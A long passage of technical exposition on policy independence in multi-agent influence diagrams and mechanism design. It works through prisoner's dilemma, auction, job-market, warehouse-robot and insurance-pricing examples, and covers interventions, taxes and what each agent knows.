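In the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner either cooperates by staying silent or defects by betraying the other, without seeing the other's choice. Mishra and colleagues use these payoffs, which are years in jail written as negative numbers, with Alice's payoff first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Alice defects | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

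Alice's payoff depends on both choices, so the mechanised graph has an arrow from Bob's rule to hers. But if Bob cooperates with probability *q*, Alice expects 4*q* − 5 from cooperating and 2*q* − 2 from defecting. Defecting is better by 3 − 2*q*, which is at least 1, so her only best response is to defect, whatever Bob's policy is.

Here the set of best responses R(ρ, θ) is the same for every policy ρ of the other agent at the actual θ, although it would vary with ρ at some other θ. The designer can test this by finding the best responses to each deterministic ρ. If the set is the same each time, it is also the same for every randomised ρ, because the payoff against a randomised policy is an average of the payoffs against deterministic ones.

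The designer should also check how far the payoffs can change before the independence fails. Mishra and colleagues point out that the payoff for mutual defection could fall to just above −5 without changing what the prisoners do. The payoff for mutual cooperation has less room to rise. If it rose from −1 to 0, Alice would be indifferent when Bob cooperated but would still prefer to defect when he defected, so her set of best responses would depend on his policy.

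Sometimes a designer only needs an agent to avoid one particular action, whatever the others do. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows that comparing actions in pairs can fail to reveal that a rational agent will avoid an action. Suppose an agent has three actions and its opponent has two. The first yields 4 against one of the opponent's actions and 0 against the other, the second yields the reverse, and the third always yields 1. Neither of the first two is always better than the third. But choosing between them by a coin toss yields 2 on average against either of the opponent's actions, so a rational agent never takes the third. A linear program can find such mixtures.

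### One rule that is always best

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values the item at 10. If the only rival bids 6, every bid above 6 wins the item for 6, a gain of 4. If the rival bids 12, every bid below 12 loses and gains nothing, while a higher bid would win at a loss of 2. The set of best responses therefore changes from all bids above 6 to all bids below 12, which is policy dependence even at the actual payoffs. But a bid of 10 is in both sets, and it is a best response to any other rival bid too. As Garrido-Merchán explains, this is because the bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what the bidder pays.

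For many purposes, it is enough that some single rule belongs to R(ρ, θ) for every ρ. Game theorists call such a rule dominant. The designer can test a candidate rule against each of the other agent's deterministic policies.

Agents may not use a dominant rule even when one exists. Suppose the rival values the item at 6 but bids 12, and the first bidder bids 0. The rival wins and pays nothing. The first bidder would have to pay 12 to win, so neither can gain by changing their bid alone. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the item goes to the bidder who values it less. To rule out this equilibrium, a designer has to assume that agents avoid any rule that is sometimes worse than another and never better.

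Garrido-Merchán argues that exploration gives this assumption some support for trained agents. If the rival occasionally tries a bid of 3, bidding 10 gains 7 and bidding 0 gains nothing. But if such bids are rare, the average gain from switching from 0 to 10 is small, and learning may be slow.

Language models may also respond to how an auction is described. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) sets up auctions with three language-model bidders, whose values are whole numbers from 0 to 49. Some prompts guide the model through the possible cases, and others state the best strategy. The prompts don't change the game, so if changing the prompt changes the bids, at least some bidders are not following the dominant rule.

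### How much it costs to ignore the other agent

If no rule is best against every policy, a designer may accept one that is never far from the best. The loss from using rule π when the other agent's policy is ρ is

L(π, ρ) = max EU(π̂, ρ) − EU(π, ρ),

where the maximum is over all the rules π̂ that the agent could have used. Approximate independence requires some rule whose loss is at most ε for every ρ. An agent that settles for anything within ε of the best could then use this rule all the time.

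A firm that hires everyone gets 0.5 if only hard workers go to university. It would get 1.5 by hiring only graduates, so its loss is 1.

The loss for any other behaviour by workers is easy to calculate. Hiring a hard worker instead of rejecting them gains the firm 4, and hiring a lazy one costs it 2. If hard workers go to university with probability *x* and lazy ones with probability *y*, hiring the graduates gains the firm 2*x* − *y* per worker in the population. Hiring the non-graduates gains it 1 − (2*x* − *y*). The firm that hires everyone loses out only when one of these amounts is negative, so its loss is

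max(0, *y* − 2*x*, 2*x* − *y* − 1).

If 90% of hard workers and 10% of lazy ones go to university, the loss is 0.7. There is no loss if 2*x* − *y* is between 0 and 1. All three kinds of equilibrium found earlier are in this range, so a designer who considered only those would conclude that the firm could safely ignore what workers do.

No other fixed rule has a smaller worst-case loss. Suppose the firm hires graduates with probability *a* and non-graduates with probability *b*. It loses 2(1 − *a*) + *b* if only hard workers go to university, and *a* + 2(1 − *b*) if only lazy ones do. The two losses add up to 4 − *a* − *b*, which is at least 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. To guarantee a smaller loss, the firm has to know something about the workers' policy.

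The measure covers only the agent's own payoff, but a choice that doesn't lower that payoff may greatly affect others. If the firm rejected all non-graduates in the partly sorted equilibrium, its payoff would stay at 0.5, but the worker's would fall from 4 to 1 until workers adapted. Garrido-Merchán similarly warns that when nobody can gain more than ε by changing policy alone, behaviour may still be far from every exact equilibrium, and payoffs may differ from equilibrium payoffs by much more than ε.

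Each version of independence implies the ones to its right in this table, but not the reverse:

| Decision | No arrow | Best responses never change | One rule is always best | Smallest worst-case loss from a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's call to the tree doctor (if he chooses well in every situation) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Alice's choice in the prisoner's dilemma | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
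| A bid in a second-price auction | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| The firm's hiring | No | No | No | 1 |

### Responding to an action

An agent can respond to what another agent does without needing to know that agent's policy. Robot two does this in the warehouse if it chooses well at either speed.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define when a single decision responds to a variable. A policy responds to a variable if, in some circumstances, setting the variable to a different value would change the decision. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

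Their graphical test for a response incentive has two steps. The designer first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that give the agent no useful information. An observation is useless in this sense if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from the utilities downstream of the decision. A response incentive on a variable is then possible if and only if a directed path still leads from that variable to the decision. As with the arrows between decision rules, a remaining path means only that some payoffs and probabilities would create the incentive.

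In one of their examples, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects their education, and education affects their grades. Gender affects none of these. Because the school helps predict grades, the system has an incentive to respond to race, even though race isn't one of its inputs. It has no incentive to respond to gender, which is an input. If the university removes the school from the inputs, the incentive to respond to race disappears. But a missing incentive means only that some optimal policy doesn't depend on the variable, so a trained system might still respond to it.

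A variable has a response incentive only if the agent has information about it and a reason to use that information. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The number of graduate students in the class has a response incentive. Student illness doesn't, because the lecturer can't know about it in advance, although it would matter. The reviews of the lecturer's latest paper don't either, because they are known but irrelevant.

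The theorem covers a single decision, so to use it in a game the designer has to fix the other agents' policies and treat their actions as chance events. The test can then show whether an agent has reason to respond to another's action, but not whether the agent's best rule would change if the other's policy changed, because that policy is now fixed.

An agent can also depend on another's policy without responding to any action. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one of them wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. This player doesn't see the other coin in time to respond to it, but their best choice still depends on the opponent's policy. If the opponent shows heads with probability 0.7, showing heads is worth 0.4 on average and showing tails is worth −0.4. The best choice switches to tails when that probability falls below 1/2. The firm in the job market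 both responds to an applicant's degree and needs to know the workers' policy. When the prisoners play only once, they don't respond to each other's actions or need to know each other's policies.

Because of this difference, hiding an action can create a policy dependence. Suppose robot two could no longer see how fast robot one moved. With the earlier payoffs, a patrol is worth 5 and staying put is worth 6 − 2*f*, where *f* is the probability that robot one moves quickly. Robot two should patrol only if *f* is above 1/2, so it now needs to know robot one's policy. In other cases the designer wants a response, and Everitt and colleagues mention a shutdown button, which an AI system should have an incentive to respond to.

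### Why a designer may want independence

Independence makes behaviour easier to predict. If the firm had a single best rule whatever workers did, the forecast that treated that rule as fixed during the university lottery would have been right. The designer also doesn't have to decide which equilibrium to expect when agents have a dominant rule, as long as they use it.

Policy independence also lets the designer solve for the independent rule first, and it may make training easier. Garrido-Merchán notes that a learning agent can treat other agents as part of a fixed environment only if they have stopped changing. If the same rule is best against all the other agents' policies, their learning doesn't change what the agent should learn, though it may affect how quickly the agent learns it.

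Another reason is resistance to manipulation. If an agent adapts to others' policies, somebody can choose a policy in order to exploit this. Suppose Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, each seeing what the other did in previous rounds. Garrido-Merchán describes a type of policy, due to Press and Dyson (2012), that fixes a relationship between the two players' long-run average payoffs whatever the opponent does. With the payoffs above, Alice could use this one:

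| What happened in the last round | Probability that Alice cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 9/11 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 2/11 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 1 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Alice's average payoff then exceeds −2 by three times as much as Bob's does. Bob's best response is to cooperate every time, which gives him about −1.62 and Alice about −0.85. Alice does better than the −1 each would get if both always cooperated. If Bob were committed to defecting whatever Alice's policy was, both would get −2, and she would gain nothing from using this policy. Against this policy, his commitment would lower his payoff by about 0.38 per round, but it would remove her reason for adopting it.

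### When independence is the wrong demand

In a single round of the same game, Alice should defect whatever Bob's policy is. When the game repeats, her choice can affect what Bob does later, so her best policy depends on how she expects him to respond, which independence can prevent.

Suppose both players use a policy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Each player values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, where γ is between 0 and 1. If Alice keeps cooperating, she gets −1 in every round, which is worth −1/(1 − γ) in total. If she defects, she gets 0 now and −2 in every later round, which is worth −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

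−1/(1 − γ) ≥ −2γ/(1 − γ), or γ ≥ 1/2.

At γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth −2.5 and defecting −3. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth about −1.67 and defecting about −1.33, so the threat of punishment is too weak. Even a patient Alice should defect if she expects Bob to defect in every round whatever she does.

If a designer stopped the players from reacting to each other's past actions, neither could punish a defection. Both would then defect in every round and get −2 instead of −1. Garrido-Merchán points out that a single bit of memory is enough for a policy to sustain cooperation, but that a policy with no memory can sustain only mutual defection.

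Allowing the dependence makes the outcome harder to predict. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than −2. The designer can therefore infer very little about how much the players cooperate from knowing that they have reached an equilibrium.

Whether cooperation is welcome also depends on who is cooperating. Two sellers who keep prices high by threatening to undercut each other harm their customers, so a regulator may have good reason to demand independence. In an exploratory experiment in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), copies of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct set prices in competing pairs. Each copy could read its last 30 rounds and was told to maximise long-run profit. Prices were above the Nash level in both conditions. This alone doesn't show that the models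 were rewarding or punishing each other, since they had no training in the task and may simply have chosen high prices. The experimenters also wrote prompts that hide the rival's price, and comparing results with and without that information can help separate these explanations.

### Writing the requirement

A usable requirement should settle these points:

- Name the decision rule and the policy it must not depend on. Say whether indirect dependence through other agents also counts.
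- State how the agents choose: by best response, by choosing well in every situation, or by settling for something within a given margin of the best.
- Give the payoffs and probabilities for which the requirement must hold, such as "the firm's current payoffs, with 40% to 60% of workers hard-working".
- Say which policies of the other agent to consider. These may be all possible policies or only the ones it might plausibly adopt.
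- Decide whether the whole set of rational rules must stay the same, or whether one rule that is always best will do. If some loss is acceptable, give the maximum, and set a separate limit on the effect on others.
- Say whether the agent may respond to actions it observes.
- Say whether the agents will meet again, and whether independence would prevent any cooperation that the designer wants to keep.

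## Removing a dependence by changing the structure of the game

In the job market, the firm's best hiring rule depends on which workers go to university. A designer can use payments to make the firm's rule independent of the worker's policy for particular payoffs, but payments don't change the causal graph. To guarantee independence for every payoff and probability, the designer has to change who decides, what they observe, or what affects what.

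### Four basic changes

Mishra and colleagues build every intervention out of four primitive ones:

| Primitive intervention | What it does | Example in the job market |
|---|---|---|
| Fix an object-level variable | Replaces the variable's probability distribution, and possibly its parents | Send every worker to university |
| Fix a mechanism variable | Replaces a decision rule, the way an agent picks it, or a set of parameters | Order the firm to reject everyone |
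| Add an object-level variable | Adds a variable with its own distribution and arrows | Introduce an aptitude test that the firm sees |
| Remove an object-level variable | Deletes a variable and all its arrows | Close the universities |

A designer can fix a variable at a random value as well as at a single chosen one, as the university lottery does with the worker's decision. The designer can also delete an arrow. If the designer hides education from the firm, the hiring decision loses that input, but the firm still chooses its own rule. The order of interventions can matter. If one intervention sends a worker to university and a later one keeps the same worker out, the worker stays out.

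Mishra and colleagues prove that the four primitives are sound and complete. They define an intervention as a function that maps the probability distributions produced by a game's rational outcomes to those of a changed game. Soundness means that each primitive is such a function, which follows almost directly from the definitions. Completeness means that every such function can be reproduced by some sequence of primitives. The proof constructs this sequence by adding every variable of the new game, removing every variable of the old one, and then attaching the new rationality relations. Turning the job market into the warehouse this way would take five additions, five removals and two new relations.

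The theorem guarantees that the list of primitives omits nothing, but the general construction removes the original game entirely and builds a new one. It doesn't show how few steps a change needs or which steps are feasible. The theorem would hold with only three primitives, because removing a variable and adding a new version has the same effect as fixing it. The list is still useful because using it requires the designer to write down each part of a proposed change separately.

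### Three ways to free the hiring rule

Under the best-response test, the worker's rule matters to the firm's rule through two paths. One is the path through temperament described earlier, which is open because the firm observes the university decision, a collider. The other is the single arrow from the worker's rule to the university decision, through which the rule affects what the firm is likely to observe.

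The designer could dictate the firm's rule, for example by ordering it to reject everyone. This deletes the arrows into the firm's rule, because the firm no longer chooses one, but it cuts neither path.

Forcing every worker to attend university deletes the arrows into the university decision from temperament and from the worker's rule. Both paths include the arrow from the worker's rule, so deleting it breaks them.

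Hiding education from the firm deletes the arrow from the university decision to the hiring decision. That arrow is on neither path, but deleting it works because the firm no longer observes the university decision. The longer path closes because the university decision is now an unobserved collider with no observed effects. The single-arrow path no longer ends at something the firm observes.

Mishra and colleagues don't give payoffs for these changes, so the following figures are a new calculation from the original payoff table, assuming that everyone knows about the change and adapts.

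| Change | What workers do | Worker's payoff | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the firm to reject everyone | Nobody goes to university | 0 | −0.5 |
| Order the firm to hire everyone | Nobody goes | 5 | 0.5 |
| Force everyone to attend | Everybody goes | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Hide education from the firm | Nobody goes | 5 | 0.5 |

If everyone has to attend, the firm hires them all, as it does in the equilibrium where everyone chooses to go. If the firm can't see applicants' education, hiring one is worth 0.5 on average and rejecting one is worth −0.5, so it hires everyone. A degree then can't help a worker get a job, so nobody gets one. Before either change, the worker's payoff could be 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. It is 5 when education is hidden and 3.5 when attendance is forced.

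The graph doesn't show which value the designer should impose. Banning university would cut the same arrows as making it compulsory, and the worker would get 5.

### Why not simply dictate the rule?

Mishra and colleagues think dictating the firm's rule goes somewhat against the spirit of mechanism design, in which the designer tries to bring about good outcomes while leaving agents free to make their own rational choices. Dictating the rule also requires the designer to know which rule is right and keep it up to date. If the share of hard workers fell to 1/4, a firm that couldn't see education would switch to rejecting everyone and get −0.25, while a firm ordered to hire everyone would get −0.75.

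The same objection applies to forced attendance. It makes the firm's rule independent of the worker's policy only by taking away the worker's choice, so that the policy no longer has any effect. Of the three approaches, only hiding education leaves both parties with a real decision.

The designer could intervene on the firm's decision rule more mildly, by requiring the firm to treat graduates and non-graduates alike and letting it choose the best rule that does so. This restricts the firm's options instead of picking one, and would have the same result as hiding education.

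Hiding education doesn't lower the firm's payoff here because the firm gained nothing from seeing degrees. Suppose instead that university lowered a lazy worker's payoff by 6, so that perfect sorting was an equilibrium. Compared with that equilibrium, hiding education would lower the firm's average payoff from 1.5 to 0.5 and raise the worker's from 2 to 5.

Galdin and Silbert (2025) found a different pattern of winners and losers in a real labour market. *Making Talk Cheap* examines coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where a carefully tailored application used to be a sign of ability. They estimated a model on data from before language models were widely used, then simulated the market without this signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers' surplus rose by less than 1%, while workers'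 surplus fell by 4%, even though workers no longer spent effort on applications.

Workers were worse off mainly because applicants on the platform set their own prices. Without the signal, they compete more on price, and more able workers tend to have higher costs. The job market game has a fixed wage, so a designer who relied on that game would miss this effect.

### If the graph omits an arrow

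Hiding education fails if the firm can infer it from something else. Suppose the hiring system reads work histories, and a gap in employment lets it guess with 90% accuracy whether an applicant went to university. The work history is an effect of the university decision, so observing it reopens the path through temperament.

In one equilibrium, hard-working people then go to university with probability 9/16 and lazy people don't go. The firm hires everyone who looks like a graduate and three quarters of the rest. A non-graduate gets a job with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.775, for an expected payoff of 3.875, and a hard-working graduate gets the same after the cost of university. This is less than the 4 that workers get in the partly sorted equilibrium when the firm can see education directly.

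The designer may also want to keep other signals. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) finds that AI writing tools make freelancers' cover letters less informative to employers, and suggests that the loss could be worse in markets with fewer credible alternatives. The graph needs to include these signals whether the designer wants to block them or keep them.

Hiding education also fails if education directly affects the firm's payoff. Suppose a degree makes each hire worth 1 more to the firm, and a quarter of workers are hard-working. If nobody studies, hiring everyone yields −0.75 and rejecting everyone yields −0.25, so the firm should reject them. If everyone studies, hiring everyone yields 0.25, so the firm should hire them. Because the firm can't see who has a degree, it needs to know the workers' policy to decide whether to hire.

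Forced attendance has a different weakness. Workers who must go to university may still choose how hard to study, and the firm may see their grades. If lazy people find studying harder, grades can play the role that degrees did before, and the firm again needs to know how workers behave.

A dictated rule stays independent even if the graph is incomplete, provided the firm obeys it. But the designer may still be wrong about how workers will respond and what the rule will cost. Real agents may also communicate through channels missing from the graph, which is a reason to test the system as well as the graph.

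### Side effects on other dependences

A change that removes one dependence may remove or create others. Before any change, the best-response test gives three arrows into each party's rule. Hiding education removes only the target arrow, which runs from the worker's rule to the firm's. Dictating the firm's rule removes all three arrows into it, so the firm also stops responding to its own payoffs and to the share of hard workers. Forced attendance removes the target arrow and all three arrows into the worker's rule, because that rule no longer has any effect and every version of it is equally good.

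Proposition 1 in Mishra and colleagues can be used to predict the side effects of an intervention. Intervening on a variable X removes a dependence if it deletes an arrow into X on every path that creates the dependence. The intervention may add a dependence if it creates a new path.

As printed, the proposition counts only arrows from other object-level variables, so the designer must also count the arrow from the worker's rule to the university decision to cover forced attendance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because hiding education removes the dependence without deleting any arrow on either path.

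A designer who changes what an agent observes should rerun the full test. Removing an observation closes a path on which it was a collider, unless the agent still observes one of the collider's effects, but it can open a path on which the observation was the middle of a chain or fork. Hiding an action therefore removes a dependence in the job market but creates one in the warehouse, where robot one's speed is the middle of a chain from its rule to breakages.

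### The smallest set of changes

When several paths create a dependence, one change may not break them all. Mishra and colleagues treat the choice of variables as a hitting-set problem. For each path, the designer lists the variables that arrows on the path point to. The designer then looks for the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest set containing at least one variable from every list.

Suppose robot two can't see robot one's speed, and moving quickly both breaks things and crowds the aisles. Robot two's payoff depends on breakages and crowding, so two paths make robot one's rule matter to it:

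- robot one's rule → speed → breakage → robot two's payoff
- robot one's rule → speed → crowding → robot two's payoff

The lists are {speed, breakage, payoff} and {speed, crowding, payoff}. Either speed or robot two's payoff alone hits both lists. But fixing the speed takes away robot one's choice, and a payoff that ignored breakages would give robot two no reason to keep the warehouse in order. If the designer rules out both options, the only hitting set left is {breakage, crowding}. The designer could bolt down the shelves so that speed no longer causes breakages, and give the robots separate lanes so that speed no longer causes crowding.

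The cheapest set of changes may not be the smallest. If fixing the speed costs 10, while bolting the shelves costs 3 and adding lanes costs 4, the two physical changes are the better choice because they cost 7 together.

Mishra and colleagues suggest measuring how robust a dependence is by the size of the smallest set. This measure is uninformative unless the designer first excludes some variables. Every path from a decision rule begins with the arrow to its own decision, so taking over that decision always breaks the dependence, and the smallest set never has more than one member. (The printed definition leaves out this arrow, as Proposition 1 does. Taken literally, that definition has no solution in the job market, because the single-arrow path would have an empty list.) The method also never yields hiding education as a solution, since the hiring decision is on neither path.

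Finding the best set can be hard in large graphs. Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash (2022), in *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification*, study the related problem of finding the cheapest experiments from which a researcher can calculate a particular causal effect. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. They also reformulate it as a hitting-set problem, which they solve exactly or approximate to within a logarithmic factor of the lowest cost. They aim to learn about a system rather than redesign it, so their theorem doesn't establish how hard the designer's problem is. But the designer can still use the weighted hitting-set problem, and can exclude any variable that is off limits by giving it infinite weight, as they do.

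Akbari and colleagues assume that the graph is known, and a hitting set is guaranteed to block only the listed paths. Suppose the designer has overlooked that moving quickly also drains a charger both robots share. Bolting the shelves and adding lanes would leave this path open, but fixing the speed would close it, because this path also starts with speed. A change near the source of a dependence therefore gives some protection against arrows missing from the graph further downstream.

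### Changing information while keeping the dependences

Sometimes the designer wants to hide or reveal information without changing which mechanisms matter to which decision rules. Mishra and colleagues call such an intervention incentive invariant. For each mechanism and decision rule, a path creating a dependence must exist after the intervention if and only if one existed before.

An incentive-invariant change can still change behaviour a lot. Suppose the designer reveals temperament to the firm. The best-response test gives the same arrows as before, because the worker's rule still affects what the firm is likely to observe. But a firm that chooses well for every applicant now hires all the hard workers and no lazy ones, and nobody goes to university. The worker gets 2.5 on average and the firm 1.5.

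The result also depends on which test the designer uses. Under strategic reachability, revealing temperament removes the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's, since the firm has nothing left to infer from a degree. A designer who uses this test can therefore also meet the original requirement by revealing temperament, though this is worse for the worker than hiding education.

A change meant to reveal information can end up concealing it if the designer's graph omits an agent. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models applicants who can buy AI help with written work and can also prove their ability in supervised trials. When trial capacity increases, which should make ability easier to see, the company selling the AI help can respond by changing its product and prices. In some cases, a higher minimum capacity leads the company to switch from serving able applicants,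 in an equilibrium that reveals ability, to serving weaker ones, in an equilibrium that conceals it. A designer could not predict this switch from a model containing only applicants and employers.

An insurance example in Hammond and colleagues shows how the two tests can give different results about hiding information. Two firms set prices knowing which of them currently insures each customer. Some customers readily switch insurer and others never do. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority proposed banning different prices for new and existing customers. In the model, this means hiding each customer's current insurer from the firms when they set prices.

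The ban is incentive invariant under the best-response test. Under strategic reachability, the ban adds an arrow from each firm's share of existing customers to the pricing rules. Before the ban, a firm could choose the best price for each group without knowing the groups' sizes. Afterwards it has to choose one price for both, so their sizes matter.

In the model, both firms charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244 before the ban. After the ban, the firm with 60% of customers charges everyone £288 and its rival charges everyone £250. The average customer's benefit, after paying for insurance and any switching, falls from £52 to about £23. If the regulator also removed the £38 cost of switching, both firms would charge £224 and the benefit would rise to £72.

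In 2022, the regulator introduced a ban and rules that made it easier to stop automatic renewal. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, found that existing home insurance customers had been paying an average of £95.38 more than new ones, and that the gap fell to £49.17. They found no statistically significant effect on overall home insurance prices, so the evaluation doesn't confirm or refute the model's forecasts. They estimate that motor insurance prices fell by £6.63 per contract.

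The motor figures also show why average prices are a poor test of whether the dependence has gone. New customers paid £20.76 more than existing ones before the ban and £109.19 more afterwards. Existing customers are less risky to insure, and the old practice of raising their prices each year had offset most of the resulting price difference. A firm can ignore how long a customer has been with it and still charge long-standing customers less because they are less risky.

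## Changing payoffs, timing and what each agent knows

Taxes and rewards work by changing what the agents want, so their effect depends on who knows about them when choosing a policy.

### A tax on going to university

Suppose a government imposes a tax of 5 on every worker in the job market who goes to university. Even a hard-working graduate who gets a job then ends up with 5 − 1 − 5 = −1, while a worker who doesn't go gets at least 0. Workers who know about the tax therefore don't go, whatever the firm does. A firm that also knows about the tax will treat non-graduates as a representative sample and hire them all.

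An announced tax is a pre-policy intervention, so the designer changes the payoffs first and then finds the equilibria of the new game. A tax that surprises everyone is a post-policy intervention. The designer then takes the equilibria of the old game and recalculates the payoffs. It is also possible that the worker knows about the tax and the firm doesn't, in which case the worker adapts to the firm's old decision rule. These figures are a new calculation from the original payoff table:

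| Equilibrium before the tax | Worker's payoff before | Both know | Only the worker knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes to university | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Half of the hard-working go | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2.75 |
| Everybody goes | 3.5 | 5 | 0 to 3 | −1.5 |

When both the worker and the firm know about the tax, nobody pays it, and workers stop putting effort into degrees that don't improve their chances. If everybody used to go to university and only the worker knows about the tax, the firm still rejects at least two fifths of non-graduates, so workers avoid the tax but lose job offers.

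Hammond and colleagues point out that the distinction depends on what agents know, not on the order of moves in the game. A tax that falls due ten years after graduation is still a pre-policy intervention if workers and firms know about it when they choose their policies.

Sometimes a change in payoffs has the same effect no matter which agents know about it. Mishra and colleagues give the example of lowering the payoff for mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma from −2 to −3 each. Both prisoners still defect whether or not they know, so their total payoff falls from −4 to −6.

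### From what each agent knows to a forecast

An intervention is visible to an agent if the agent can adapt its policy to it. Mishra and colleagues prove that any pattern of visibility can be represented as a timeline. Whichever interventions each agent sees, primitive interventions can be arranged in an ordered list of batches so that each agent's view of the game matches the state of the game after one of the batches.

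The proof relies on undoing changes. In the earlier example, the worker has an undisclosed job offer and the firm has undisclosed hiring quotas. The first batch of changes adds the job offer, and the worker then chooses a policy. The second batch removes the offer and adds the quotas, and the firm then chooses its policy. The theorem covers only what the agents see, so the designer needs a final batch to restore the offer before calculating what happens.

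Their Algorithm 1 uses this timeline to answer a question about the game:

1. Split the interventions into ordered batches and the agents into groups, so that each group sees the game as it stands after its own batch.
2. Apply the first batch.
3. Find the rational outcomes of the resulting game for all agents whose policies are still open, and pick one at random.
4. Fix the policies of the first group as they are in that outcome, and leave the other agents free.
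5. Apply the next batch and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next group, until every agent has a policy.
6. Apply any remaining changes and calculate the probabilities and payoffs.

The printed pseudocode fixes each group's policies before applying that group's batch, but the theorem and the paper's examples require the order given here. If a batch sets an agent's decision or decision rule, that agent makes no further choices.

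When only the worker knows about the tax, the first batch is empty and the firm is in the first group. The algorithm finds an equilibrium of the untaxed game, fixes the firm's rule, then adds the tax and lets the worker respond.

The order of the groups can affect the answer. An agent in a later group responds to the actual policies of earlier groups, even if it doesn't know about the changes that led to them. In the example with the job offer and the quotas, the firm would respond to a worker's policy that makes sense only because of an offer the firm doesn't know about, unless the firm chose first. The theorem allows either order, so the designer has to decide which is more realistic.

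The algorithm is intractable in general, partly because calculating even one probability in a large graph can be hard. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, note that this problem is PP-complete, and so at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. The calculation takes time exponential in the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree, so it is manageable when the treewidth is small.

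The algorithm also has to find equilibria at every round. An agent with five yes-or-no observations and two actions has 2³², or more than four billion, deterministic decision rules. Mishra and colleagues therefore expect such algorithms to be practical only when the treewidth and the numbers of agents and actions are all limited, and they test theirs only on small teaching examples.

### A reward that only one prisoner believes in

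Mishra and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to show that adding a reward can lower the agents' expected total payoff. The designer raises the payoff for mutual cooperation from −1 to 0 each but tells only Alice, so Bob still defects. The game as Alice sees it has two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If she follows each with probability 1/2, the expected total payoff is ½(−5) + ½(−4) = −4.5, compared with −4 before the reward.

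This result depends on Alice choosing each option with probability 1/2. In the game she has in mind, if Bob cooperates with probability *q*, she expects −5(1 − *q*) from cooperating and −2(1 − *q*) from defecting. Cooperating is therefore weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better than defecting and is worse unless she is certain that Bob will cooperate. If Alice avoids weakly dominated choices, she defects and the total stays at −4. If she cooperates with probability *r*, the total is −4 − *r*, which gives the fall of 0.5 when *r* is 1/2.

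The paper describes two ways to set this up and gives −4.5 for both. In one, the reward is real but hidden from Bob. In the other, the designer shows Alice the reward and withdraws it before Bob chooses. The algorithm gives −4.5 only for the second. When the reward is hidden from Bob, he chooses first and defects, and Alice then responds to his actual policy. Against a defector she gets −2 by defecting and −5 by cooperating, so she defects. The designer therefore has to specify both whether Alice knows about the reward and whether she knows that Bob doesn't.

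A larger promise would give Alice a reason to cooperate. If she believes mutual cooperation gives each agent *x*, with *x* above 0, she does better by cooperating when she thinks the probability that Bob will cooperate is above 3/(3 + *x*). This threshold is 3/4 for a promise of 1 and 1/2 for a promise of 3. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in this game is the one whose action does better against an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or not. The promise would therefore have to exceed 3 for such learners to tend to cooperate.

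Deceiving Alice does harm that the total doesn't include. Whenever she cooperates, she spends five years in jail instead of two, while Bob goes free. If she finds out, she may also stop trusting the designer. Suppose the designer later offers her an honest payment for cooperating while Bob defects. The offer must exceed 3 if she is sure of being paid, but 3/β if she thinks the chance of being paid is β. At β = 1/2, an honest designer has to offer, and then pay, more than 6.

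### Guarantees when there are several equilibria

A designer who doesn't know which equilibrium the agents will reach can't forecast just one result. Hammond and colleagues mention checking every equilibrium or assigning a probability to each, but it can be unclear how to choose the probabilities. In the job market example, two of the three kinds of equilibrium allow a whole range of hiring rules. The partly sorted equilibrium has a probability of one third if each kind is equally likely, but almost zero if the probability is spread evenly over hiring rules.

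Mishra and colleagues use a strict test that needs no such probabilities. To improve a worker's chance of getting a job, they require that

min Pr(job) over the new equilibria ≥ max Pr(job) over the old equilibria.

The paper's example moves the job market to "EffortVille", where everyone is hard-working. In the original game, the worker is certain to get a job in two kinds of equilibrium and has a 17/20 chance in the partly sorted one. The 9/10 printed in the paper is the chance for hard-working people only. Leaving the game unchanged would fail the test because 17/20 is less than 1.

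EffortVille has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, nobody goes to university and the worker gets 5. In the other, everybody goes and the worker gets 4. The second holds as long as the firm would hire at most 4/5 of non-graduates. (The paper's list appears to swap the labels for going and not going.) The firm hires every worker in both, so the change passes the test.

EffortVille fails the same test for the worker's payoff, since the worst new equilibrium gives 4 and the best old one gives 5. But the equilibrium that gives 4 depends on the firm being willing to reject some non-graduates even though they would all be hard-working. A firm that chose well for every possible applicant would hire them, leaving only the equilibrium that gives 5.

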